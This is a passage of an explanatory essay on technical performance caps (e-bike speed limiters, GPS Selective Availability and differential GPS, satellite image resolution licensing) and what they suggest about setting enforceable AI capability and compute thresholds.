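# Regulatory limits on technical performance and what they imply for AI thresholds

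## What is a performance cap, and what must a regulator be able to do to set one?

A performance cap is a rule that forbids anyone to make, sell or release a technology beyond a stated value of a measured parameter. Governments have capped the accuracy of civilian GPS receivers, the sharpness of commercial satellite images, the length of encryption keys in exported software, and the weight and speed of small drones. Since 2023 they have also set numerical thresholds for artificial intelligence. In November 2026 the chief scientist of OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies, went further by proposing a limit that developers would agree not to cross.

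Most technical rules set a minimum standard. A bicycle's brakes must stop it within some distance, and its frame must survive some load. *EN 15194:2017* (2017), the European standard for electric bicycles, is mostly of this kind, covering the machine's significant hazards and how to guard against them. A performance cap is a more unusual rule because it prohibits products that perform too well, which puts the regulator at odds with the engineers and customers who want the better version.

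Two other kinds of rule resemble caps. A trigger threshold is a stated value above which duties such as reporting, testing or licensing begin, but it forbids nothing outright. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a standard way to place heavier obligations on some companies and not others. A ban on a use forbids an act without restricting the product. For example, a 30 mph speed limit is a ban on a use, while a device that stops the car from going faster than 30 mph enforces a cap. The European Union's AI Act contains both a ban and a trigger. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) lists the Act's tier of prohibited practices and the extra duties that start once a model passes a certain amount of training.

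Caps also differ in whom they bind. Some forbid everyone from building anything above the cap. Others limit only what a company may sell, or what the state will release while keeping the better version for itself. For a decade, GPS gave the military a precise signal and civilians a degraded one. A cap on release is easier to reason about than a cap on building, because the better version already exists and its owner knows what it can do, whereas a regulator who caps building has to argue about a machine that nobody has seen yet.

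### The steps

Whoever wants to set a cap has six jobs to do.

1. Name the harm.
2. Choose a parameter that tracks it. This is nearly always a proxy parameter, a quantity that regulators use because it is easy to measure and they think it moves with the harm.
3. Fix a value.
4. Measure whether products comply.
5. Find a control point, meaning a place where the regulator can enforce the limit: a signal, a licence, a factory, an export declaration.
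6. Decide who revises the number, and when.

Failure at any one of these can make the cap ineffective, even if the regulator does the other five well.

### The electric bicycle

The speed limiter on an electric bicycle is a simple enough example to follow through all six. A sensor counts the turns of the wheel, and a controller calculates the speed and gradually reduces the motor's power to zero near the limit. The rider can still pedal faster, but without help from the motor.

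The limit on electric bikes comes from a legal exemption. The European Commission's paper *Commission interpretation of the categorisation of cycles designed to pedal* (2016) quotes the clause, which exempts a pedal cycle from EU motor-vehicle rules if its motor has a maximum continuous rated power of 250 watts, cuts out when the rider stops pedalling, and cuts out before the bike reaches 25 km/h. Britain has the same wattage limit and a cut-off at 15.5 mph, according to the government's guidance, *EAPC standards and legal requirements*. A bike within those limits needs no registration, insurance or vehicle tax.

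According to Roetynck (2025), the European limits for electric bicycles came from an existing product rather than a study of injuries. Lawmakers drafting a directive on mopeds wanted to exempt electric bicycles, so they wrote in the figures of the most popular model of the day, the Yamaha PAS, which had a 250-watt motor and gave assistance up to 25 km/h. Roetynck, who runs a trade association for light electric vehicles and lobbied on the law from 1999, was on the losing side of the argument but saw it first-hand. If this account is right, the regulator did the third job (fix a value) by copying a product and more or less skipped the first.

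Speed is a decent proxy for harm. The energy that a bike and rider bring to a collision rises with the square of their speed, so at 45 km/h they carry 3.24 times as much as at 25 km/h. Power is a looser proxy, and Roetynck has argued for decades that the law should drop it. The law also measures power as "continuous rated power", which is roughly what a motor can put out for a long time without overheating. The same motor can deliver a good deal more for a short burst up a hill. The 250-watt limit hasn't changed, but ZIV, the German bicycle industry association, complains in *Questions about e-bikes/EPACS* that ever more powerful machines now qualify as bicycles on paper while they ride more like mopeds.

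ZIV's remedy is an additional cap of 750 watts on the assistance that reaches the drive wheel. Its main reason for choosing 750 is that American rules have used that figure for years and the market accepts it, so the new number would also be borrowed.

A regulator must also be able to measure performance. The rule concerns what the motor does at a given speed, so a valid test must separate the motor's push from everything else that can turn a wheel. In 2026, police in Birmingham used a test that didn't do this, although the limit in the law was clear. Officers lifted the rear wheel of Matin Zandi's cargo bike, spun the pedals by hand, saw the speedometer climb past 15.5 mph and concluded that the bike was illegal, according to Carscoops in *Police Crushed A Man's Legal $8,000 e-Bike* (2026), which retells a BBC report. They had measured how fast a hand can spin an unloaded wheel. The bike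 was legal, but it had been crushed by the time anyone established that. The force later apologised, the charges were dropped, and police began to look for another method, according to ebiketips in *Police to stop using "bogus" e-bike speed test* (2026).

The best place to enforce a cap is the factory, because there are fewer factories than streets to inspect. British rules require manufacturers to fit control devices that prevent tampering, as Isle of Anglesey County Council explains in *Electrically assisted pedal cycles*. Officials can also stop bikes at the border. Cycling Industries Europe (2026), an industry body, reports that Greek authorities held around 500 containers at the port of Piraeus in June 2025, 360 of which carried undeclared e-bikes. The offence was the missing declaration, not the bikes' speed, but the case shows how many machines officials can reach in one place. Police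 have to deal with the bikes that get past both the factory and the border. ebiketips, in *"No place on our roads and pavements," says government* (2026), reported 7,049 seizures by 31 UK forces, a rise of 83 per cent. The figure doesn't show whether the rise came from more illegal bikes or more policing.

Getting round an e-bike's speed limiter is not hard. CONEBI (2025), the European bicycle industry's association, lists the usual ways: a tampering kit, a change to the motor's settings, or an "off-road mode" that the maker supplies and the owner uses on the road. A common kit sits between the wheel sensor and the controller and passes on only half the pulses, so the controller registers 25 km/h when the bike is doing 50. These methods work without any change to the legal limit or the factory test, because the owner has the bike at home and the limit is only a setting inside it. CONEBI also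 complains that some products exceed the limit from the start and are still sold as ordinary e-bikes.

Finally, a regulator must be able to revise the cap. When the EU rewrote the law in the early 2010s, Roetynck's side persuaded a committee of the European Parliament to drop the power limit. By Roetynck's account, the European Cyclists' Federation and CONEBI then intervened, and the full Parliament rejected the change. Manufacturers had reason to defend a limit on their own products, because it makes an e-bike legally a bicycle, with access to cycle paths and no insurance plate, and CONEBI's members sell bicycles. A cap that protects a company's market gives that company a reason to defend it. The numbers have not changed for more than 25 years, though ZIV reports that the Commission plans to revise them as part of a new law on personal mobility devices.

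Europe allows faster electric bicycles but treats them as motor vehicles. In most member states the owner then needs type approval, registration, a driving licence, insurance and a motorcycle-type helmet, and has to stay out of the cycle lane. So the 25 km/h limit is a cap on what a shop may sell as a bicycle and a trigger threshold for everything else. A trigger threshold has much the same effect as a cap, whatever the statute calls it, if the duties above it are so heavy that hardly anyone will take them on.

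### Caps that stop at the border

Governments have often set caps through export controls. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Guichet.lu's *Definition of dual-use items* gives the example of a computer "of a certain capacity" that could be used to manufacture missiles. An export licence is a government's permission to send a given item to a given destination. The rule can use a technical parameter to determine which items need a licence, so that exporters may ship freely below a set value but must apply above it. This threshold is formally a trigger, but it works as a cap if officials refuse every application.

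One country's controls achieve little if another country sells the same thing, so exporting states draw up common lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement has the broadest, covering conventional arms and dual-use technology. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* dates its founding to December 1995 and puts its membership at 42 states. According to the World Trade Organization (WTO), members agree on the lists by consensus, and each then applies its own national controls. The commitment is political, and no central body enforces it.

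These lists try to manage the problem of foreign availability, which means that a buyer may be able to get a comparable product from suppliers outside the regulator's reach. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) includes foreign availability among its published criteria for choosing dual-use items, along with whether states can control the export effectively and whether the item can be specified clearly and objectively. *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009), an Oxford thesis, finds that international export control assumes much the same conditions, namely that states know whom to target, can control the transfer of technology and can define what they are controlling. The last two conditions are very hard to meet when the technology travels as software.

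### The AI vocabulary

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers train the weights in two main stages rather than writing them by hand.

In pretraining, the model tries to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. The average error on text the model has not seen is its pretraining loss, and lower is better. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, credits reinforcement learning with teaching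 models skills such as solving science problems and writing code, and points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. For pretraining, engineers estimate it as about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens takes roughly 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers can calculate this before training begins, which is a large part of why compute appeals to regulators. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends compute as an objective, if indirect, proxy for risk that allows early intervention.

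In a capability test, testers set tasks for a finished model, or for a version partway through training, and score the results. A capability threshold is a stated level on such tests at which some rule or commitment takes effect. Its wording can describe the harm almost directly. The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes as one hazardous capability enabling "a nontechnical expert to develop, acquire, or deploy a chemical or biological weapon". That is far closer to what people fear than a count of multiplications, but far harder to measure. The bicycle had a mild version of the same trade-off, between the wattage on its label and its actual performance on a hill.

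### Triggers so far, and some proposals for caps

Nearly all current AI thresholds are triggers. The EU AI Act sets one at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set one at 10<sup>26</sup>. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing compute regime attaches obligations to training compute; none of those obligations is to stop. The regimes rely on figures that companies report themselves, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, so measurement is weak even for compute, the easy parameter. The companies' own frameworks mostly work the same way but use capability instead of compute. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind trigger stronger security and deployment controls but barely address who may obtain the capability afterwards. That paper proposes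 using the same thresholds to sort users into tiers of access, which is similar to the old GPS arrangement.

Some recent proposals are caps in the full sense. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes compute thresholds at which development would pause, which regulators could revise quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains an example treaty that would delay superintelligence until developers can build it safely. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal, by Jakub Pachocki, would have developers adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would commit to not crossing a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Kaplan replied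 within two weeks with Anthropic's loss curve and a list of the measure's drawbacks. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, judged that such a limit would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing development.

These caps limit what anyone may build, so the government would have no better version to compare against. Pachocki's cap would also begin as a promise among competitors, without customs checks or licensing to enforce it. Can a limit on an AI model's capabilities be enforced, and if so, on which parameter and at which control point?

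## Why did the United States degrade civilian GPS, and why did it stop?

From 1990 to 2000, the US Department of Defense deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, a practice it called Selective Availability (SA). Few regulators have been better placed to enforce a limit, because the department ran every satellite and could set the size of the error from the ground without the cooperation of manufacturers, importers or customers. The limit on accuracy still failed, because users could cheaply measure the error and subtract it.

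### How a receiver finds its position, and how SA spoiled it

A GPS satellite carries a very accurate clock and broadcasts a coded sequence, together with the time and data about its own orbit. *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a study that the RAND think tank did for the White House, explains that the receiver generates the same code and shifts its copy until it matches the one arriving from the satellite. The size of the shift gives the signal's travel time, and multiplying that time by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite.

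The satellites orbit about 20,200 km up, so the signal from one directly overhead takes around 67 thousandths of a second to arrive. The signal travels at the speed of light, about 30 centimetres per nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so a clock error of one millionth of a second puts the measured distance off by about 300 metres.

Three distances would be enough to fix a point if the receiver had a perfect clock. It has a cheap one, so it must solve for four unknowns: three coordinates and its own clock error. Each satellite supplies one equation:

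measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × receiver's clock error)

A GPS receiver needs signals from four satellites to solve for its three position coordinates and its clock error. An error shared by all the satellites would be absorbed into the clock error and leave the position unchanged, so Selective Availability (SA) had to give each satellite a different error to make positions less accurate.

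The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) describes two ways the United States could degrade the civilian signal. The first, "dither", varied the timing of the satellite's clock. The second, "epsilon", could put false orbit data into the broadcast, so that the receiver would measure its distance from the wrong place. Military receivers held cryptographic keys that let them remove both errors. The dither also wandered in a way that stopped civilians from quickly averaging it out by standing still, according to the government's *GPS & Selective Availability Q&A*, prepared for the switch-off in 2000.

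SA was the largest source of error in an error budget published by the National Research Council. It typically added an error of 24 metres to the measured distance from one satellite, equivalent to a clock error of 80 nanoseconds. The next largest error, 7 metres, came from the signal's delay in the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere. The satellites' natural clock and orbit errors came to 3.6 metres, and every other error was under 2 metres. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total was 25.3 metres with SA and 8.1 without. Doubling each total allows for the typical spread of satellites across the sky, and doubling it again gives the radius within which about 95 per cent of position fixes fall, which was 101 metres with SA and 32.5 without.

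### Where the 100 metres came from

The designers of GPS planned two grades of service from the start. They expected the simpler civilian code to be inherently less accurate, locating users to within about 100 metres, compared with about 10 metres for the military code. But Pace and colleagues report that cheap civilian receivers achieved 20 to 30 metres in early tests.

In the late 1970s a report by the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting civilian accuracy to between 300 and 500 metres, and the official specification for the civilian service became 500 metres. On 28 June 1983 the Department of Defense announced that civilians would get 100-metre accuracy instead. It began using Selective Availability (SA) on 25 March 1990, with a new generation of satellites that could apply it.

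The figure fell by a factor of five before anyone enforced it, ending at the accuracy the designers had first expected civilians to get. That looks more like a return to the original plan than the result of measuring the danger. The government was also encouraging civilians to use the signal it intended to degrade. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, President Reagan offered GPS to civil aviation for free.

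### What the cap kept from an enemy

The United States reasonably feared that an adversary would guide weapons with its free signal. Without GPS, a cruise missile navigates by gyroscopes and accelerometers, whose errors build up during flight. Pace and colleagues compared such units with GPS as degraded by SA. A unit that drifted by one degree an hour, close to the best that a developing country could legally buy, became less accurate than GPS after about two minutes. A unit ten times better, which fell under export restrictions, became less accurate after ten minutes. On a long flight, then, even the degraded signal was more accurate than the export-restricted unit.

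The value of SA therefore depended on how much the last few tens of metres of accuracy mattered to an attacker. Pace and colleagues modelled a cruise missile with a 125 kg explosive warhead. Guided only by the degraded signal, it would probably miss a single building, and a more accurate signal helped only if the attacker also knew the building's position to within a few metres. The degraded signal was accurate enough for a target as large as a port or an airfield. Nuclear, chemical and biological warheads could land hundreds of metres away and still be effective. Ballistic missiles such as the Scud gained 20 to 25 per cent in accuracy from GPS, which Pace and colleagues considered too little to matter, and the degraded signal provided most of that gain.

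SA could therefore disrupt only a fairly narrow range of attacks, in which someone with no other source of accuracy aimed conventional weapons at small fixed targets. The Department of Defense thought these attacks were worth guarding against. According to the National Research Council, the department argued that enemies would more likely use the plain civilian signal than the correction methods described below, because the plain signal takes less skill to use. American forces could also find and jam or destroy any local station that broadcast corrections.

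The Council's committee didn't believe this. It expected that anyone sophisticated enough to operate a GPS-guided weapon could also run a correction station. Such a station is small, takes less than an hour to install, and can transmit in short, low-power bursts that are hard to detect.

### The first war

SA had been on for less than six months when the Pentagon turned it off. Iraq had invaded Kuwait, American troops were heading for a desert with few landmarks, and the army did not have enough military receivers. Scientific American's *GPS and the World's First "Space War"* counts only 550 military "Manpack" sets, which weighed eight kilograms and cost $45,000 each. The Pentagon bought more than 10,000 civilian receivers, according to the National Research Council, although Scientific American puts the number of the main model available in the Gulf at about 3,500. Some soldiers had their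 parents mail them receivers, which they attached to their vehicles with Velcro or duct tape.

SA degraded all these receivers, so the Pentagon set the error to zero in September 1990 and kept it there until 1 July 1991. It could not do this for its own side only, because SA was part of the signal that the satellites broadcast to the whole world. *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001), an official page, confirms that nobody could apply SA by region, so any Iraqi with a civilian receiver got the improvement too. The Pentagon removed the error again at the start of the 1994 operation in Haiti, also because American forces lacked military receivers.

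I think the most damaging fact about SA as a security measure is that, in SA's first war, the United States needed the better civilian signal more than it feared the enemy's use of it.

### How differential GPS removed the error

Differential GPS (DGPS) uses a second receiver at a known location to measure the error in the signal. The following example uses invented but realistic numbers to show how this works.

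1. A station stands at a point whose position surveyors have measured very precisely. From the satellite's broadcast orbit, its computer calculates that satellite A should be 21,000,000 metres away.
2. The station's receiver measures 21,000,031 metres. The extra 31 metres consist of 24 of dither and 7 of ionospheric delay, though nobody needs to know the breakdown.
3. The station broadcasts a short radio message: for satellite A, subtract 31 metres.
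4. A boat some distance off is really 21,040,000 metres from satellite A. Its receiver measures 21,040,032. That includes the same 24 metres of dither, 6.5 metres of ionospheric delay (the signal took a slightly different path) and 1.5 metres of noise from the boat's own electronics.
5. The boat's receiver subtracts 31 and gets 21,040,001. An error of 32 metres has shrunk to one.

The receiver does this for every satellite in view and then solves for its position in the usual way.

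The dither cancels completely. It looked random to any single user, but it came from the satellite's clock, so every receiver in view had the same error at the same moment. Errors from false orbit data would cancel less well as the boat moved away from the station, because the angle to the satellite would differ between them. Networks of stations can correct for that too. The remaining error comes mostly from receiver noise, reflections of the signal off nearby surfaces, and differences in the atmosphere between the two places. Pace and colleagues put the accuracy of ordinary DGPS at 1 to 5 metres.

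That is better than both the undegraded civilian signal and the military signal, because the correction removes natural errors as well as artificial ones. Pace and colleagues suggest that SA may have pushed users towards DGPS. If so, the cap encouraged people to acquire more accuracy than it removed.

The Pentagon could have made corrections go stale sooner by changing the error faster, but making it larger would not have made it harder to subtract. The DGPS station sends the error's rate of change along with the error, so the error remaining after correction is half the acceleration times the square of the time since the last message. The National Research Council calculated that at a typical SA acceleration of 4 millimetres per second squared, this reaches 0.2 metres after 10 seconds. Without SA, only the natural wander of the satellite's clock matters, and reaching 0.2 metres would take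 22 minutes. SA therefore obliged DGPS operators to send a message about every ten seconds, which was well within the capacity of a radio beacon. The Pentagon had also agreed with the Department of Transportation that the error would not change by more than 2 metres per second, according to the National Academies, the Council's parent body.

By 1995, private companies were selling corrections across most of the populated world, and other parts of the US government were building systems to provide them for free. The Coast Guard planned 50 stations along the coasts and the Great Lakes, each sending corrections from a marine radio beacon. The National Academies give the network's accuracy as 1.5 metres at best, at distances of up to 460 km from a station. The Army Corps of Engineers, which is part of the Department of Defense, had agreed to help extend the network along the Mississippi. The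 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was preparing to use its Wide Area Augmentation System to relay corrections to aircraft by satellite. Anyone with a suitable receiver could use that signal, according to the National Academies' *Federal Aviation Administration GPS Augmentation Systems*.

These agencies had good reasons to remove the error. The Coast Guard expected its system to halve navigation-related groundings and collisions. But the government was now spending money both to add the error and to remove it.

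### From "within a decade" to midnight tonight

Two 1995 studies gave Washington conflicting advice about SA. The National Research Council called continued reliance on it "a strategy that will ultimately fail". Its recommendation, in the words of the National Academies, was that SA "should be turned to zero immediately and deactivated after three years". Pace and colleagues found no compelling economic or security reason either to keep SA on in peacetime or to turn it off. They doubted that ending it would help the market much, since the market depended more on falling prices, and they wanted the government to keep it as a wartime option and to consult allies first. They also thought the debate was distracting from more important work on electronic countermeasures.

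Both studies recommended that the military deny GPS by jamming it where the fighting was. GPS signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground, so a modest transmitter can drown them out. Jamming affects only the area around the jammer and lasts only as long as someone keeps it running. SA had no effect on DGPS corrections or on GLONASS, the Russian satellite system, which carried no deliberate error, but jamming can block both.

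The obstacle was that many American military receivers locked on to the civilian code before moving to the encrypted one, so jamming the civilian signal could also cut off American troops' access to GPS. The committee believed receivers could be built to lock directly on to the encrypted code, and that the forces could learn to operate under jamming in less than three years.

The congressional clause in UNOLS's *Defense Authorization Conference Report* barred the Secretary of Defense from using Selective Availability (SA) after 1 May 1996. The bar would lapse once the Secretary submitted a plan to deny GPS to hostile forces without hindering civilians and to make American receivers harder to jam.

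President Clinton's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (White House, March 1996) set a slower timetable. It said the government intended to end SA "within a decade", to give the armed forces time to prepare. From 2000 the president would decide each year whether to continue SA, based on a recommendation that the Secretary of Defense made jointly with other departments. This was sensible because the Pentagon would have to make a fresh case for SA each year, whereas previously it had continued unless somebody acted.

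SA ended after its first review. Two of the president's advisers, Samuel Berger and Neal Lane, reported in memos released by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) that Defense Secretary William Cohen saw "minimal military utility" in SA, far outweighed by the benefits of better civilian GPS. Cohen rated the risk of enemies exploiting GPS as low and said the military could block the signal regionally if a threat appeared. Most of Cohen's memo is still blacked out, so his reasoning is known mainly from their summary.

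The advisers gave another reason in the memo: "We hope to discourage Galileo's development." European governments were then deciding whether to build Galileo, their own satellite system, and they later did. The National Research Council had suggested the same reason five years earlier, and its joint report with the National Academy of Public Administration warned that SA "sustains foreign doubts" about American intentions, as Lopez reported in *Flight International*. NASA's administrator flew to a conference in Edinburgh to tell the Europeans about the decision in person. *Deselecting Unavailability*, written for Inside GNSS by an editor who was in the audience, describes the timing as "hardly coincidental".

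Officials publicly justified the decision by citing civilian demand. By 2000 people were using more than four million receivers, and officials expected the market to reach $8 billion that year, according to the government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*. A car navigation system could be off by a block or two, and regulators were about to require mobile phones to report the location of emergency calls. The Q&A document also acknowledged that the spread of DGPS was a factor in the decision. By then 34 countries had installed DGPS beacons, according to *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*.

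It is hard to rank these reasons. DGPS had removed most of SA's military value by 1995, but SA lasted five more years. During that time, the Pentagon gained a substitute it was willing to rely on, and Galileo gave the White House a reason to act early. On 1 May 2000, Clinton announced that the degradation would stop at midnight (Clinton, 2000, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

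### Before and after

The change took effect at about 04:05 Greenwich time on 2 May 2000, and unmodified receivers became more accurate within a minute or two. The National Geodetic Survey's *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* compares a full day before the change with a full day after it at a fixed station in Erlanger, Kentucky. On 1 May, 95 per cent of fixes fell within 45.0 metres of the true position, and on 3 May, 95 per cent fell within 6.3 metres. An ordinary user would have seen larger errors, because the station had a high-grade receiver that used two frequencies to correct for the ionosphere. The world air-sports federation tested from a moving vehicle in south-east England, and Lopez reports that the average error was 13.8 metres and that every fix was within 32 metres of the true position.

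Clinton's order barred the Department of Defense from doing anything that would prevent the reactivation of SA. His advisers explained in their memo that removing the feature would be costly and that it might be useful against an unexpected threat. In public, officials said that the United States had no intention of ever using it again. Six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government issued a notice that SA was still off and that the policy had not changed.

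In September 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites, GPS III, would not have the feature used to degrade civilian signals. The stated aim was to remove uncertainty for civilian users around the world, who had no control over the feature and could worry about it even if the government didn't intend to use it.

### The limit inside the receiver

The United States also restricted GPS receivers, and this separate restriction outlasted SA. For many years the US Munitions List, which sets out the goods that need a military export licence, included GPS receivers designed to work above 60,000 feet (about 18,300 metres) and at 1,000 knots (about 515 metres per second) or more. Engineers call these the CoCom limits, after the committee that coordinated Western export controls during the Cold War. A long-range ballistic missile exceeds both limits soon after launch,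 but an airliner cruises at roughly 12,000 metres and 250 metres per second, so the limits affected very few civilian customers.

Manufacturers complied by adding a few lines of code. The receiver calculates its position and speed, compares its altitude and speed with the limits, and withholds the result if it is over. The rule covered only receivers operating above both limits, but some manufacturers, to be safe, programmed theirs to stop reporting above either one. Amateur balloonists discovered the difference, because a weather balloon drifts no faster than the wind but can climb past 30,000 metres. A receiver that applies the limits separately stops reporting at around 18,000 metres, while one that shuts off only when both are exceeded works for the whole flight.

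Software receivers weakened this cap further. In these, a general-purpose radio digitises the raw signal, and a program on an ordinary computer matches the codes and calculates the position. The structure of the civilian signal is public, so a programmer can write a receiver without a speed check. Open-source programs such as GNSS-SDR already do all of this processing, and users can delete any speed check from the source code, much as the owner of an electric bicycle can change a setting in the motor.

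Some of the control remains in force. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate their exports of missile technology, lists satellite-navigation receivers designed or modified for airborne use that can navigate at more than 600 metres per second. It sets no altitude threshold. Companies that export finished receivers still have to take the speed threshold into account, but it is much harder to apply to someone who downloads the receiver software and buys the radio separately.

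## How did limits on the sharpness of satellite images loosen?

The US government owned the GPS satellites and could degrade their signal directly, but it regulates commercial imaging satellites through licences because companies own them. Every American operator has needed a licence since 1992, and for years the government used these licences to limit the sharpness of the images companies could sell. The resolution limit went from about 1 metre in the 1990s to 50 centimetres, and then to 25 centimetres in 2014. In 2020 the government mostly stopped setting limits in advance and began comparing each new satellite's images with those customers could already buy elsewhere.

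### What the number measures

The limits concerned ground sample distance (GSD), the width on the ground of one pixel, so a smaller number means a sharper image. For a camera looking straight down,

GSD = height of the orbit × width of one detector element ÷ focal length

A satellite camera with detector elements 0.008 mm wide and a focal length of 16 metres has a GSD of 30 cm from an altitude of 600 km. From 500 km, the same camera would have a GSD of 25 cm. Tilting the satellite to photograph something off to one side increases the GSD because the target is farther away. One satellite therefore has a range of GSDs, which is awkward for a rule that depends on a single number.

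Halving the ground sample distance (GSD) puts four times as many pixels on the same object. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about 8 pixels at 1 m, 32 at 50 cm and 130 at 25 cm. As a rough guide, an analyst can count the tracks in a railway yard at 1 m, tell a flat wagon from a box wagon at 50 cm, and tell a saloon car from an estate at 25 cm.

GSD is a good proxy for what an enemy could identify in a picture. It doesn't measure how often the satellite passes overhead or how soon the customer gets the image, which matter more when the target is a ship or a column of trucks.

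### Who chose the number

Vedda (2017), in *Updating National Policy on Commercial Remote Sensing*, describes the first American law on the subject, from 1984, as too restrictive and mostly a failed attempt to privatise the government's Landsat satellites. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 replaced it and made a private industry possible. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences.

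In 1994, President Clinton directed officials to favour licences for satellites no better than those other countries had or planned. President Bush's policy of April 2003 encouraged American companies to build systems superior to any foreign one, but allowed the government to keep the "best resolution, most timely delivery" for itself and buyers it approved. The policy's two aims conflicted whenever a company built such a system, and officials had to resolve the conflict licence by licence.

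The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) reprints in full a 2017 memorandum between the departments that sets out how they bargained. Commerce sends each application to the Departments of Defense, State and the Interior, and to the intelligence director and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. If the departments disagree, a committee meets, and if it can't settle the matter, its chair drafts a licence that must include any conditions Defense or State has judged necessary. A department that objects has five working days to take the dispute to a committee of assistant secretaries, and after that to a board of under secretaries. The chairs of both bodies must also include those conditions in their drafts. Disputes that remain after that go to the cabinet secretaries and finally to the president.

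Defense and State prevailed when the departments deadlocked. To set a looser limit than the Pentagon wanted, Commerce had to be willing to take a dispute over one company's camera to the White House.

### From 1 metre to 25 centimetres

An American company launched the Ikonos satellite in 1999 and sold its images at a resolution of about 1 m. Around the end of 2000, NOAA began to license satellites with a resolution of 50 cm. According to Vedda, when Bush signed the 2003 policy, the only commercial satellites flying with a resolution of around 1 m were American.

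The 50 cm limit began to restrict companies once they had better cameras in orbit. By 2014 DigitalGlobe owned two satellites that could take images sharper than 50 cm, GeoEye-1 (41 cm) and WorldView-2 (46 cm). It had to degrade their images to 50 cm before selling them, as SpacePolicyOnline's *DigitalGlobe Wins Permission To Sell Higher Resolution Imagery* explains. For GeoEye-1, this cut the number of pixels per square metre of ground by about a third, from almost six to four.

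Merging pixels permanently discards detail, so customers could not restore a coarsened image the way GPS users could subtract the error that Selective Availability added. Their only way around the limit was to buy images taken by a different satellite.

In June 2014 DigitalGlobe announced that the government had moved the limit to 25 cm. The company could immediately sell pictures from its existing satellites at full sharpness. Its next satellite, WorldView-3, was due for launch that August and would have a resolution of 31 cm. DigitalGlobe could offer those pictures to commercial customers only once the satellite had been operational for six months. GeoEye-2, then under construction, would also have a resolution of 31 cm. The new limit therefore did not restrict the sharpness of pictures from any satellite the company had in orbit or under construction.

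People usually attribute the relaxation to foreign competition, but the dates only partly support this. Of the foreign satellites Vedda lists with a resolution of 1 m or better, the sharpest in orbit in June 2014 had a resolution of 70 cm. They included France's two Pléiades satellites and South Korea's Kompsat-3. His list is a sample, but it suggests that American companies were still ahead even under the 50 cm limit. The US government seems to have responded to competition it expected, much as it did with Galileo.

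The US government waited to loosen its limits on radar images, and American companies missed the market. A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellite builds a picture from the echoes of pulses it sends out, so it works at night and through cloud. German and Italian satellites were taking radar images at 1 m resolution from 2007. In 2017, Vedda found no American company competing in commercial radar imagery and described domestic regulation as "an insurmountable barrier to entry" up to then. He also argues that strict US export controls on satellites prompted other countries to build their own. If he is right, the controls helped create the foreign supply that later made them useless.

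### The separate limit on Israel

Images of Israel have a separate limit. A 1996 law, the Kyl–Bingaman amendment, bars American companies from selling images of Israel that are sharper than those available from commercial sources. NOAA set that level at 2 m until 2020, when it changed the figure to 40 cm, which allows 25 times as many pixels for the same area.

This design is sensible because the limit can follow the market without Congress repeatedly amending it, but the limit changed only when an official reviewed the market and published a new figure. The figure stayed at 2 m for almost nine years after Pléiades, a foreign satellite with a resolution of 70 cm, reached orbit in 2011. The satellite's resolution didn't prove that its owner was selling sharp images of Israel, but it was a good reason to check.

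The clause is still in force. The Code of Federal Regulations requires it in every licence, even those for ordinary satellites, and applies it to processed products as well as original images.

### The 2020 rule

NOAA replaced the whole licensing system with a rule that took effect on 20 July 2020. Officials now sort each satellite system by whether anyone can already buy the kind of images it will produce.

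| Tier | Who already sells comparable data | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources outside the US licensing system, such as foreign companies | Reporting, inspections and the Israel limit |
| 2 | Only US licensees | The same, plus obeying orders to suspend or limit imaging, and getting the owner's consent before taking detailed pictures of another satellite |
| 3 | Nobody | Much the same as Tier 2, plus temporary limits written for that system |

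The rule treats two products as "comparable" if one is a market substitute for the other. GSD is only one factor, alongside the parts of the spectrum the instrument records, how often it can return to the same place, the time of day it passes, and any restrictions foreign governments impose. Data counts as available if a private buyer can get it "readily and consistently". An applicant may submit evidence that a rival already sells the same thing, which gives companies a reason to gather market data for the regulator.

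NOAA sorts satellites into tiers without considering how dangerous their pictures are. A satellite that could photograph every American air base would go into Tier 1 if a French company already sold equivalent pictures. This makes sense if the purpose is to stop the United States from adding to the danger, since refusing the licence would leave the French pictures on sale. When a foreign company catches up, NOAA can also move an American satellite to a lower tier, where its extra conditions no longer apply.

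The numerical limits now belong in Tier 3, and they have an expiry date:

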